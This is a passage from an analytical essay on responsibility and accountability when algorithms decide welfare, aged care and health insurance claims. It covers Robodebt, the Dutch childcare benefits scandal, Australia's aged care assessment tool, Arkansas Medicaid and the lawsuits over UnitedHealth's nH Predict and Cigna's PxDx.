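By early 2017 the press was reporting many complaints about the scheme, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, began to look into it. Social Services sent him the 2014 legal advice together with newer advice. The Royal Commission later judged that the newer advice was wrong and that the lawyer who wrote it had been pressured. The department also told him, falsely, that the 2014 advice had concerned a different proposal. In April he concluded that the system was operating lawfully. In Bovens's terms, the Ombudsman was a forum and asked the right question, but the officials who owed him an account deceived him.

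A tribunal that heard individual appeals also rejected averaging, in what Beach calls numerous decisions. A person who won there could escape her debt, but the department kept raising debts against others in the same way. This resembles Davies's accountability sink, except that the information did reach the department, where it went no further than the individual file. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency identify tribunal decisions with wider legal significance and show them to senior officials, and that it consult front-line staff properly when designing programmes.

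The scheme continued until November 2019, shortly after the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, said that aspects of averaging were unlawful.

### What happened to the people responsible

The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the civil service, examined the conduct of sixteen current and former officials. It found that twelve of them had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times, according to ACOSS, Australia's main welfare lobby. The New Daily (2024) reports that Campbell committed twelve of the breaches and Renée Leon, who succeeded her as head of Human Services, committed thirteen. Campbell's breaches included causing averaging to resume in August 2017 when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be wrong.

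Both women had left the public service, so the commissioner could not punish them. They must disclose the findings if they seek government work again. The broadcaster SBS reported that four people who still worked there received penalties such as fines, demotions and reprimands. An official could therefore avoid a sanction by resigning or retiring. The Royal Commission had recommended changing the law so that disciplinary findings could be made against former agency heads.

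The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first decided, in April 2024, to take no action on the six referrals. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six people referred, and a different team investigated. The team heard 39 witnesses in private. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticised the private hearings, which it said the law did not require.

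Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted as a result of the investigation. The investigators had enough evidence for a finding on the balance of probabilities, but not enough admissible evidence to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, because a criminal court could not use key admissions the two made during the investigation. When an inquiry can compel people to answer questions, investigators learn more about who did what, but prosecutors may be unable to use the answers.

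The government has paid far more than any individual. In 2021 it settled a class action by Robodebt's victims for A$112 million. The judge who approved that settlement saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had not seen. The lawyers went back to court, alleging deliberate or reckless abuse of office. In June 2026 Justice Beach approved a further settlement, with A$475 million for compensation. People whose money the government took can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or an individual assessment. If a false debt contributed to someone's death, their partner and close relatives can claim for psychiatric illness.

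Beach thought the hard part of a trial would have been proving individual officials' state of mind, while holding the government liable for their actions would have been "smooth sailing". Königs would expect roughly this, though here taxpayers pay. When the government announced the settlement in 2025, Cassandra Goldie of ACOSS welcomed the money but said that the people who designed and authorised the scheme had not been held accountable (The Independent, *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*).

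Robodebt is therefore a poor example of a responsibility gap. Thompson's advice to describe outcomes narrowly helps here. Perhaps nobody caused "Robodebt" as a whole, but an identifiable person told colleagues that the plan did not involve averaging, and another misled the Ombudsman. Responsibility for those acts could be traced, but enforcement was weak. Responsibility is less clear for some of the other officials, since the National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that several honestly believed automatic averaging was no different in principle from the old practice.

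### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority's benefits office accused tens of thousands of parents of wrongly claiming childcare allowance and demanded the money back, often driving them deep into debt. Most of the damage came from how officials and judges applied a harsh law. The office also used a discriminatory algorithm, and people often describe the case in those terms.

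The law required parents to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. Suppose a mother received €13,000 in a year and had to contribute €2,000, but could prove only €1,500 of her contribution. The benefits office would reclaim the full €13,000 rather than reduce her allowance in proportion, because it held that she had been entitled to nothing. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this approach for years on the ground that the law left no choice. In October 2019 it ruled that the office could take proportion into account, although the relevant law had not changed. Officials had therefore had this discretion all along, but they and the judges had denied it existed. Software had not removed it.

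From 2013 the office used a self-learning risk model to score applications, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no explanation of the scores. The Dutch data protection authority found the office's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

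The model selected cases, so it affected who came under suspicion, while the legal interpretation determined how much they lost over a small error. If the office had picked names at random, the burden would have fallen less on foreigners, but any parent with a missing receipt could still have lost their entire allowance. Some of the worst treatment did not depend on the model. In 2014, a team of officials who suspected a childcare agency in Eindhoven stopped the allowances of more than 200 parents who used it, without first establishing that each of them had done something wrong.

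In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the benefits office, advised in a memo that the office had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and members of parliament learned of the memo only in 2020.

The Dutch parliament has held two inquiries. The first, *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020), concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the benefits office for treating parents as a group, ministers for their handling of warnings and information, parliament for passing a law that left so little room for hardship exceptions, and the administrative courts for upholding a harsh reading of that law. The second, *Blind to People and the Law* (February 2024), covered fraud policy over a longer period and across more agencies. It found that all three branches of the state had failed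 to protect people and warned that this could happen again.

The government resigned over the first report in January 2021, which is about as serious as political consequences get, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the next election and stayed in office until 2024. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. Responsibility could be traced, though more easily to institutions than to individuals. The case also fits Bovens's scheme awkwardly, because parliament was both the forum and one of the bodies that had to explain itself. To its credit, parliament included itself among the guilty, but when every branch of the state is blamed, each person in it bears rather little of the blame.

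### One word in an Australian statute

No one has found deception in a smaller Australian failure. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, unemployed people who repeatedly miss appointments or fail to search for work collect demerit points, then lose one week's payment, then two, and finally have their payment cancelled. They must then wait four weeks and apply again. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes what happened when parliament changed the rule for cancelling payments.

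Until April 2022, the law said an official "must" reduce or cancel the payment if the person had no reasonable excuse. The amendment replaced "must" with "may", so the official now had to consider whether the penalty suited the case, for example if someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. The software was not changed to allow this. If an official decided that the person had no reasonable excuse and recorded the failure, the computer cancelled the payment at once. As with the aged care tool whose results assessors could not change, the software prevented officials from using a power the law gave them.

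Between April 2022 and July 2024, 964 people unlawfully lost their payments in this way. Some might have lost them even if an official had considered their circumstances. Another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically under a related provision after the department had decided to stop such cancellations.

The mistake began at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, where the policy staff thought their lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the amendment meant. Services Australia, which ran the payments and was formerly the Department of Human Services, asked about the removal of the word "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". Four days later, the employment department assured Services Australia that the bill was meant to support existing processes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found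 no sign that Services Australia pursued the matter further.

Routine checks did not reveal the problem either. The department tested its software against its own business rules, which nobody had changed. The Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had tested the software against the law.

Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice about it, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman accepted that the position was unclear at first, but thought the department knew enough by March to act. By continuing the cancellations, the department had passed the risk of being wrong to people already living below the poverty line.

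A 2022 Australian act treats a computer's decision under the benefits legislation as a decision of the department's secretary, which makes the secretary legally responsible for it. The act also required the secretary to issue rules protecting people who used the digital service, but three years later there were none. The department explained that after the Robodebt inquiry it had waited for a government-wide approach to automated decisions. That reform was meant to prevent another Robodebt, but waiting for it delayed a safeguard that parliament had already ordered.

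Blame is harder to assign for the drafting error than for the delay. In 2021 each team had only part of the information it needed, which looks like the problem of many hands. Thompson would reply that a competent lawyer asks how a new discretion will work in practice. From March 2024 somebody had been warned and had the power to stop, so responsibility for those months can be traced. The Ombudsman can only make recommendations, but the employment department accepted those addressed to it in his second report, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

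### Michigan and South Africa

Michigan used the same arithmetic as Robodebt earlier and on a smaller scale. From October 2013, its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the software could spread them evenly over the weeks, so a person who had worked for part of a quarter and claimed benefits for the rest appeared to have lied. MiDAS then sent the person questions, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system could find fraud automatically, and the agency could demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount.

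The agency later reviewed its decisions and found that 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which staff had some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of human involvement. But 44 per cent is a very high error rate for decisions that somebody had supposedly looked at. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state settled for US$20 million. As with Robodebt, the rule could be traced, and the compensation came from public money.

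In South Africa, the evidence comes from a court case, including government documents put before the court. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays a few hundred rand a month to adults with almost no income. People could apply only online, and software checked their details against government databases and their bank accounts. The software treated anyone who had received more than R624 that month as having too much income, even if the money was a loan or a gift from a relative. People who appealed could not submit new evidence, so the tribunal consulted much the same records as the software had.

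On 23 January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria held that several of these rules were unlawful and unconstitutional, including the online-only application, the broad definition of income and the restriction on appeals. The government sought leave to appeal in February 2025, which normally suspends such an order under South African law. Responsibility for the regulations was clear because the minister had issued them in her own name, so the dispute was about whether they were lawful.

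### Failures seen in hindsight

Because inquiries follow failures, these five cases cannot show whether automated benefit decisions go wrong more often than officials' decisions do. Nobody has held an inquiry into the Dutch computers that decide most child-benefit claims, and there will never be a reason to if they work well. Robodebt's predecessor was a manual process in which officers sometimes used averaging as a last resort, and an inquiry into the automated version is not designed to count the officers' mistakes.

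Hindsight also makes warnings seem clearer than they were at the time. Readers of the Targeted Compliance Framework papers now know to look for the word "may". In 2021 that word was one small change in a large bill that officials were preparing in a hurry, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman acknowledged. Palmen's memo stands out now because she was right, and an inquiry has less reason to collect memos from lawyers whose warnings turned out to be wrong.

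Inquiries rely on witnesses, who may forget events or die before they can testify. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had told PwC, a consulting firm, not to deliver a nearly finished report on Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought it more likely that the instruction came from her deputy, Malisa Golightly, who had died before either inquiry began. It reached this view partly because Golightly managed the contract and partly because Campbell denied on oath that she had given the instruction.

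## Investigations of care assessments that assessors could not change

Australia's unemployment software cancelled payments that officials had the legal power to save, which nobody had intended. In home care for older people, the same government deliberately took such power away from assessors. Since 1 November 2025, algorithms have fixed how much funding a person gets and how urgent her case is, and the trained assessor who interviews her may not change either result, even if the assessor thinks it is clinically wrong. Automation bias hardly matters here, because even an assessor who notices an error may not correct it.

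### From interview to funding level

The programme, Support at Home, pays for nursing, personal care, cleaning and similar help so that older people can stay out of residential care. Its eight levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and an error of one level changes the amount by between A$5,300 and A$20,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. Applicants go through a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool.

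1. An assessor visits or telephones and records answers about the person's health, mobility and circumstances. She can draw on 11 validated clinical tests, for example of memory or depression. One person in four never meets the assessor, as Weisenberger (2026), in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable*, reports.
2. One algorithm turns the answers into a funding level, or finds the person ineligible for ongoing help. It takes account of what she can do for herself, how far her existing help meets her needs, and "compounding factors" that make her case more complicated than similar ones.
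3. A second algorithm puts her in a priority category, which affects how long she waits.
4. An assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to classify her, issues the decision.

The assessor still helps write a support plan and the professionals approve some services, but only within the limits the software sets (Social Mag, *Aide à domicile*, 2026). The delegate has formal authority over the funding level but almost no effective authority. The assessor's position is much like that of the clerk who typed in Ana's payslips, except that the assessor has clinical training and has spent about an hour finding out what the person needs.

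### How assessors lost the override

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance had promised assessors an override. Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law show what happened to the promised override.

In 2023 the department ran a three-month trial of the questionnaire and collected 22,002 assessments. It then hired a consulting firm, Taylor Fry, to judge whether the data were good enough for building a classification system. The consultants mostly considered a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. They wrote that it was outside their scope to judge whether the system would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker. They also thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before it affected anyone's funding. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants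 had completed the depression and incontinence scales, probably because few met the criteria for them. Assessors had seldom used the memory tests in the first half of the trial.

By mid-October 2025, two weeks before the launch, officials were settling "dot points on override". They argued that the Aged Care Act requires delegates to classify people by the criteria in the rules, and that section 81-10 of the rules sets out the criteria for each level. On this argument, a delegate cannot award level 4 to someone who meets the criteria for level 3, whatever the assessor thinks.

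The department published a revised manual on 31 October, the day before the new system began. It allowed assessors to use overrides only to recommend residential care or short-term programmes such as end-of-life care. The software kept the override button and still prompted assessors for a reason. The department planned to monitor who used the button and to raise improper use with assessors' employers, gently at first.

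Officials also prepared answers for those organisations. One expected question was how anybody could know the algorithm was right if assessors could no longer use their clinical judgement. The suggested answer was that the algorithm was based on data from over 22,000 assessments, and that assessors still used their judgement when filling in the questionnaire. The claim about judgement is true, but it concerns the algorithm's inputs rather than its results. The claim about data relies on the trial whose reviewers had declined to say whether the human decision-maker could safely be removed.

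The legal argument explains why delegates had to follow the rules, but not why the government wrote them without an exception for unusual cases. The department blacked out much of the legal advice and internal discussion that might explain this. Paul Scarr, a senator on the committee that examines such rules, complained in March 2026 that section 81-10 contains nothing about overrides and that nobody had warned the committee of a ban (Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*). He and the department may both be right, because a rule that fixes who belongs at each level rules out overrides even if it doesn't mention them, and a busy committee could easily miss that.

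### The case for a binding result

The department's defence begins with its limited budget. If one assessor would put a woman at level 3 and another at level 5, at least one of them is wrong, and an unnecessary level 5 uses money that someone else is waiting for. According to the prepared answers, the algorithm gives people with similar characteristics and needs the same funding. Letting assessors override the algorithm would bring back some of the old variation and would probably favour people with persistent families or sympathetic assessors.

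The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said in March 2026 that the tool was "doing a good job". He said that waits for an assessment had fallen from up to ten months to under one, and that A$4 billion left unspent from earlier over-allocations could now go to people in real need, according to HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026). His comparison of waits is rather generous, since it sets the longest old waits against the usual new ones. Australia's national auditor put the average wait at 53.5 days in October 2025, just before the change (ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*). Forbidding assessors to change a result is also unlikely to make assessments quicker. The unspent money is better evidence for Rae because it suggests that assessors used to award more than people needed, though people also leave money unspent when they can't find a provider.

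The tool's consistency also meant that it repeatedly failed to rank people with motor neurone disease as urgent, although they can deteriorate within months. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority pathway for them. An override would have let assessors help such patients from the first week. But the pathway covers everyone with the disease, while an override would have helped only those whose assessor noticed the problem and was willing to act.

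The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to a Senate inquiry, accepts that the government introduced the tool to make assessments consistent, but argues that the tool and other features of the programme also serve to ration care and limit spending. Rationing isn't improper in itself, since every programme with a budget has to ration somehow. But when a government does it through a clinical questionnaire, a decision about money looks like a finding about a person's health, and the person is then likely to argue with the wrong official.

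### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a report on the system on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered it unreasonably and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the software's decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Orange City Life quotes him as writing that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework ...".

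Anderson also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry. One was for plain explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms. The other was for a body to audit automated decisions. He said that without more openness the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be true, because the algorithm follows fixed rules and equations that a statistician could read, but the equations for the compounding factors were not in the published rules. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

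The department said its 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

He found that the department had no adequate way to catch a wrong result and that the assessor had no power to correct one. That would be a fault even in a very accurate system, though a less urgent one. He did not measure how often the algorithm's results were clinically wrong. Orange City Life reports that he described many of them as inappropriate, but his office worked from complaints, documents and law, and did not reassess a sample of older people.

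Evidence from other sources doesn't settle whether the assessments are accurate. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, has more than 150 examples of wrong results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The Weekly Source (2026) quoted a manager at one provider, Flexi Care, who said that 37 per cent of its requests for a higher level now fail, while virtually none did before. But providers earn more from higher levels, and a process that refused almost nobody may have been too lax. The best test would follow people at each level and see whether the care they received kept them well. The Hindustan Times article found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts had estimated how much support people with each pattern of answers needed.

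Anderson's central recommendation, out of ten, was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" it. He also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications their contracts required, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. Unqualified assessors are poorly placed both to supply the algorithm's answers and to judge when to overrule it.

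### A bill and a narrower alternative

The Senate had already passed a bill on 2 July 2026, sponsored by the opposition Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock, that would let qualified assessors override the tool's result (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give everyone assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm got it wrong. Aged Care Insite describes the override as a power to act when the tool has understated someone's needs or priority. If assessors can only raise results, spending will rise even if they are right no more often than the algorithm. The government later moved to shut down debate on the bill, which has stalled since leaving the Senate (Aged Care Insite).

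Rae promised his own solution instead. Under a procedure announced in July, assessors can refer complex cases to the department. They can also change the system's inputs, but Liao reports that the algorithm still determines the final funding. On 16 October the government announced a fuller review process for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of that year.

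A Senate committee's interim report made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Labor senators reserved their position until the final report, due in November 2027.

Whichever side is right about the override, this is not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. The rules are set out in a dated, numbered section of the law, the department ran the system under them, and ministers could ask parliament to change them. When asked on the radio whether a human could overrule the algorithm, Rae answered that "an algorithm is just a process". That is true, but he was asked because a process cannot be held responsible for its results.

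### Nurses and care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas had tried a very similar arrangement a decade earlier. Its Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for attendants who help disabled and older people to wash, dress and eat at home. Nurses used to assess each person and set the hours by their own judgement, up to 56 a week. From January 2016 nurses still did the assessments, asking nearly 300 questions, but an algorithm sorted people into groups that determined their hours. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. The state made much the same argument as the Australian department, that nurses had given different hours to people with similar needs.

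Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy, and other recipients sued the state's Department of Human Services. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order blocking the system, accepting that the cuts threatened harm that money could not later repair. In May 2018 a trial judge struck down the rule because the department had adopted it without properly notifying the public that an algorithm would set the hours.

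*Ledgerwood* established that an agency that replaces professional judgement with a formula is making a rule, which in Arkansas it must do openly. The courts did not hold that a formula may never set care hours, or that the nurses' figures had been correct. The state moved to a different standardised assessment in 2019.

The dispute also brought to light two faults in the software, the kind of evidence that Anderson's investigation lacks. The company that installed the software had used a version that ignored problems with diabetes, and a coding error concerning cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. A nurse who knew her patient might well have seen that 32 hours was too little, but she couldn't have found the coding error by assessing the patient. Letting nurses override the software would therefore have limited the damage without correcting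 the error.

### Disability insurance and "evaluative determinations"

Australia is extending the approach to disability. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* describes how the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for people with permanent disabilities, is moving towards computer-guided tools that turn an assessment of someone's needs into a budget. A 2026 change to the scheme's law lets computers make "evaluative determinations", the legal term for decisions that require judgement, such as whether a form of support is reasonable for a particular person. Robodebt's errors, by contrast, were about facts such as a person's income, which could be checked against a payslip.

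Supporters of such tools expect budgets to be more consistent, efficient and fair than those planners produce one at a time. It is also reasonable to argue that if software is going to settle these questions anyway, parliament should say so openly rather than have officials sign results they had no real part in. An express legal power gives the courts and the public something definite to examine.

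Critics call it "robo-planning". The main difficulty is that evaluative questions usually have no answer that a computer can look up. Somebody has to decide in advance how much a need for company should count relative to a need for help with bathing. This is the shift of discretion to designers that Bovens and Zouridis described. Mistakes also become harder to prove. A claimant can prove that an income figure is wrong, but if the law accepts the computer's evaluation as the evaluation, she has no obvious fact with which to challenge it.

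### Whether a right of appeal is enough

The Australian department says people who disagree with a home-care result can ask for a review within 28 days. Liao counts 989 requests from November 2025 to early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system.

| Result of review, by early June 2026 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
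| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

The department had finalised 606 requests, 65 more than these four results account for. Reviewers either affirmed or changed the decision in 224 cases, and changed it in 59 per cent of them. This overturn rate is high, but it excludes the great majority of people, who never requested a review. If assessments continued at about the 2024–25 rate, fewer than one person in a hundred requested one.

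Under the ordinary law, a review can replace only part of the override that assessors lack. A reviewer normally applies the same rules as the first decision-maker, and section 81-10 fixes the criteria for both. She can correct an answer that the assessor recorded wrongly, and the funding level may then change. But if every answer is right and the level still doesn't suit the person, she has no more power to change it than the assessor had. The South African grant tribunal, which consulted much the same records as the software, had a similar weakness. It therefore matters a great deal whether the route planned for January 2027 will let someone depart from the algorithm's result or only rerun the algorithm with better answers.

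Timing is also a problem. Anderson's report includes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who was told by the system to wait ten to eleven months. An assessor who could override the system could have dealt with that on the day, using what they had just seen. A review starts only after the decision, and someone in the family has to write the request, usually without knowing which answers produced the result. The Inspector-General of Aged Care also thinks that relying on complaints places an undue burden on people who are frail, traumatised or short of support. Some of the 215 withdrawals may have come from people who gave up, though others may have come from people who got what they needed another way.

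Appeals also correct only funding that is too low, since hardly anyone asks the department to reduce their own. Letting assessors override the result in either direction could save money as well as add spending, if they were willing to reduce funding for the person they were assessing. Judging whether professionals' overrides improve results overall requires evidence from places where they can use them.

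One advantage of reviews over informal corrections during a home visit is that they leave a central record. Each of the 132 changed decisions was a chance to check whether other people with similar answers had received the same wrong level. Anderson found that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults of this kind.

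## Court records and denial data from American health insurance

American health insurers refuse millions of requests for care every year, and patients can appeal, so there is far more evidence than in Australian home care, where reviewers had affirmed or changed only 224 results by June 2026. But much of the American evidence comes from lawsuits that no court has decided, and the statistics count refusals without showing what part software played in each.

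### Who decides whether an insurer pays

Under prior authorisation, an insurer pays for a treatment only if it has approved it beforehand. Most of the evidence concerns Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 or over and some disabled people. Traditional Medicare pays doctors' and hospitals' bills directly and has rarely required approval in advance. In Medicare Advantage, which now covers about half of all beneficiaries, the government pays private insurers to cover people instead. These insurers decided nearly 53 million requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care*.

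Insurers have good reason to check requests for care. A stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people get nursing or physiotherapy after leaving hospital, costs traditional Medicare US$16,000 on average, and some patients would do as well at home. But an insurer that receives a fixed sum for each member also saves money by refusing care the member needs.

Federal rules require a physician or another qualified professional to review a request before a Medicare Advantage plan refuses it as medically unnecessary, and some states have passed laws requiring a clinician to make denials. UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Clinicians therefore have formal authority over refusals. The lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Cigna are about whether clinicians exercised that authority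 in practice.

### nH Predict and the Lokken complaint

In 2019 UnitedHealth began using naviHealth, a company it bought the following year, to manage members' care after they left hospital. naviHealth's program, nH Predict, compares a new patient with about six million past ones to estimate how many days she will spend in a nursing facility, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The program also estimates how much she will recover, how much help she will need afterwards and how likely she is to return to hospital. An estimate based on how long similar patients stayed may differ from how long she needs, since some of them may have left because an insurer stopped paying.

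Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the company had used the nH Predict algorithm in place of physicians to refuse coverage.

They also allege that naviHealth held its staff to the program's estimates. According to the newsletter, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, the staff had less authority in practice than their qualifications suggest. However, 1 per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients, which would leave some room for judgement in any one case.

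The complaint also alleges that patients won about 90 per cent of their appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. The lawsuit bases its widely quoted "90% error rate" for the program on the first figure. That figure covers only the people who appealed, so it can't show what share of all denials were wrong.

UnitedHealth Group responds in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), relying on sworn declarations. According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, follow patients' progress and may approve care but not refuse it. Coordinators who can't tell whether a stay is medically necessary refer the case to one of about 122 physicians. UnitedHealth says that only these physicians refuse coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each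 patient without relying on nH Predict. The company says the program helps coordinators plan ahead, for example by arranging home care in time for a patient's discharge.

According to the same document, coordinators also consult nH Predict when they set the dates for checking whether a patient still qualifies, though they make the final choice. Coverage may end at each check. A patient with an estimate of 14 days might therefore be checked a week earlier than a patient with an estimate of 21, even if the physician who decides both cases never sees either estimate. This would be a form of case selection, and it is compatible with everything UnitedHealth says about who refuses coverage.

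### What the Minnesota court has decided so far

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. Two claims survived, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. They depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise about who would decide, so the patients could win without proving that they needed more care. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), their lawyers argue that members are owed damages partly because they overpaid for insurance that didn't include the promised review.

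On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much of what the patients had asked for. The *Order* (2026) covers documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, how naviHealth evaluated and paid its coordinators, and what savings UnitedHealth expected from buying the company. UnitedHealth must also identify the staff who helped decide the cases of 300 patients.

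The company may withhold the program's source code, data and rules. This probably won't seriously hinder the patients, because they have to prove how people used the estimates, and emails and staff appraisals are better evidence of that than code. The magistrate judge left the central question, whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to decide coverage, for later in the case. In October 2026, no court had ruled on how the company used the program, and the patients did not yet know whether they could represent other members in a class action.

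In October 2024, staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealth was refusing more care while it automated its reviews. According to testimony to the North Dakota Legislature (2025), the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7 to 22.7 per cent between 2019 and 2022, and its denial rate for skilled nursing homes increased ninefold. The Senate staff also found that a company committee approved a model for automatic authorisation after learning that it produced faster reviews and more denials.

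Congressional staff made these findings and did not have to meet a court's standard of proof. The figures also can't separate the effect of nH Predict from that of naviHealth, the company that used it. naviHealth took over the reviews in 2019 with its own staff and training, either of which could have raised the denial rate.

### Batches of refusals at Cigna

According to journalists at ProPublica, Cigna's PxDx software (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") flagged bills on which the treatment did not match the diagnosis, and Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* repeats ProPublica's report that doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

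At that speed, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours of doctors' time. With the six minutes per file that Ana's caseworker had, they would take 30,000 hours. If the doctors signed without opening the files, the decisions were automated despite the signatures. The average doesn't prove that this happened every time, since a doctor could have studied a few files and signed the rest unread.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna calls ProPublica's article on PxDx misleading and says the lawsuits that followed are based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

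That word matters very little. A list of which treatments go with which diagnoses is a fixed rule, and Robodebt's rule was even simpler. A better defence is that some bills need no medical judgement. If a policy never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who studied the file for an hour would have to refuse the bill too. The strength of this defence depends on how many of the 300,000 bills were like that, which we can't tell from the average of 1.2 seconds. PxDx also handles bills for treatment that patients have already received, so a wrong refusal costs them money but doesn't keep them out of a nursing facility.

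In March 2025 the court dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits and some of their other claims. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that both sides filed. Hoff (2026) reported that on 30 October the two plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people, arguing that a class action was the only realistic way to handle the case. That figure is how many people the plaintiffs think the practice affected, not a finding that Cigna wrongly refused them all. Both lawsuits are against companies, so they have not made the doctors who signed refusals into moral crumple zones.

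### What the inspector general counted

The inspector general of the US health department, who audits federal health programmes, published two studies in June 2026. They cover June 2024 requests to 19 Medicare Advantage insurers, which had 29.3 million members, or 86 per cent of everyone in such plans, according to Healthcare Dive. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examines admission to skilled nursing facilities. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* examines long-term hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation, which provide more intensive and expensive care.

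| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | More than half | About a third | 43% |
| Long-term hospital | Almost two-thirds | About a third | 36% |

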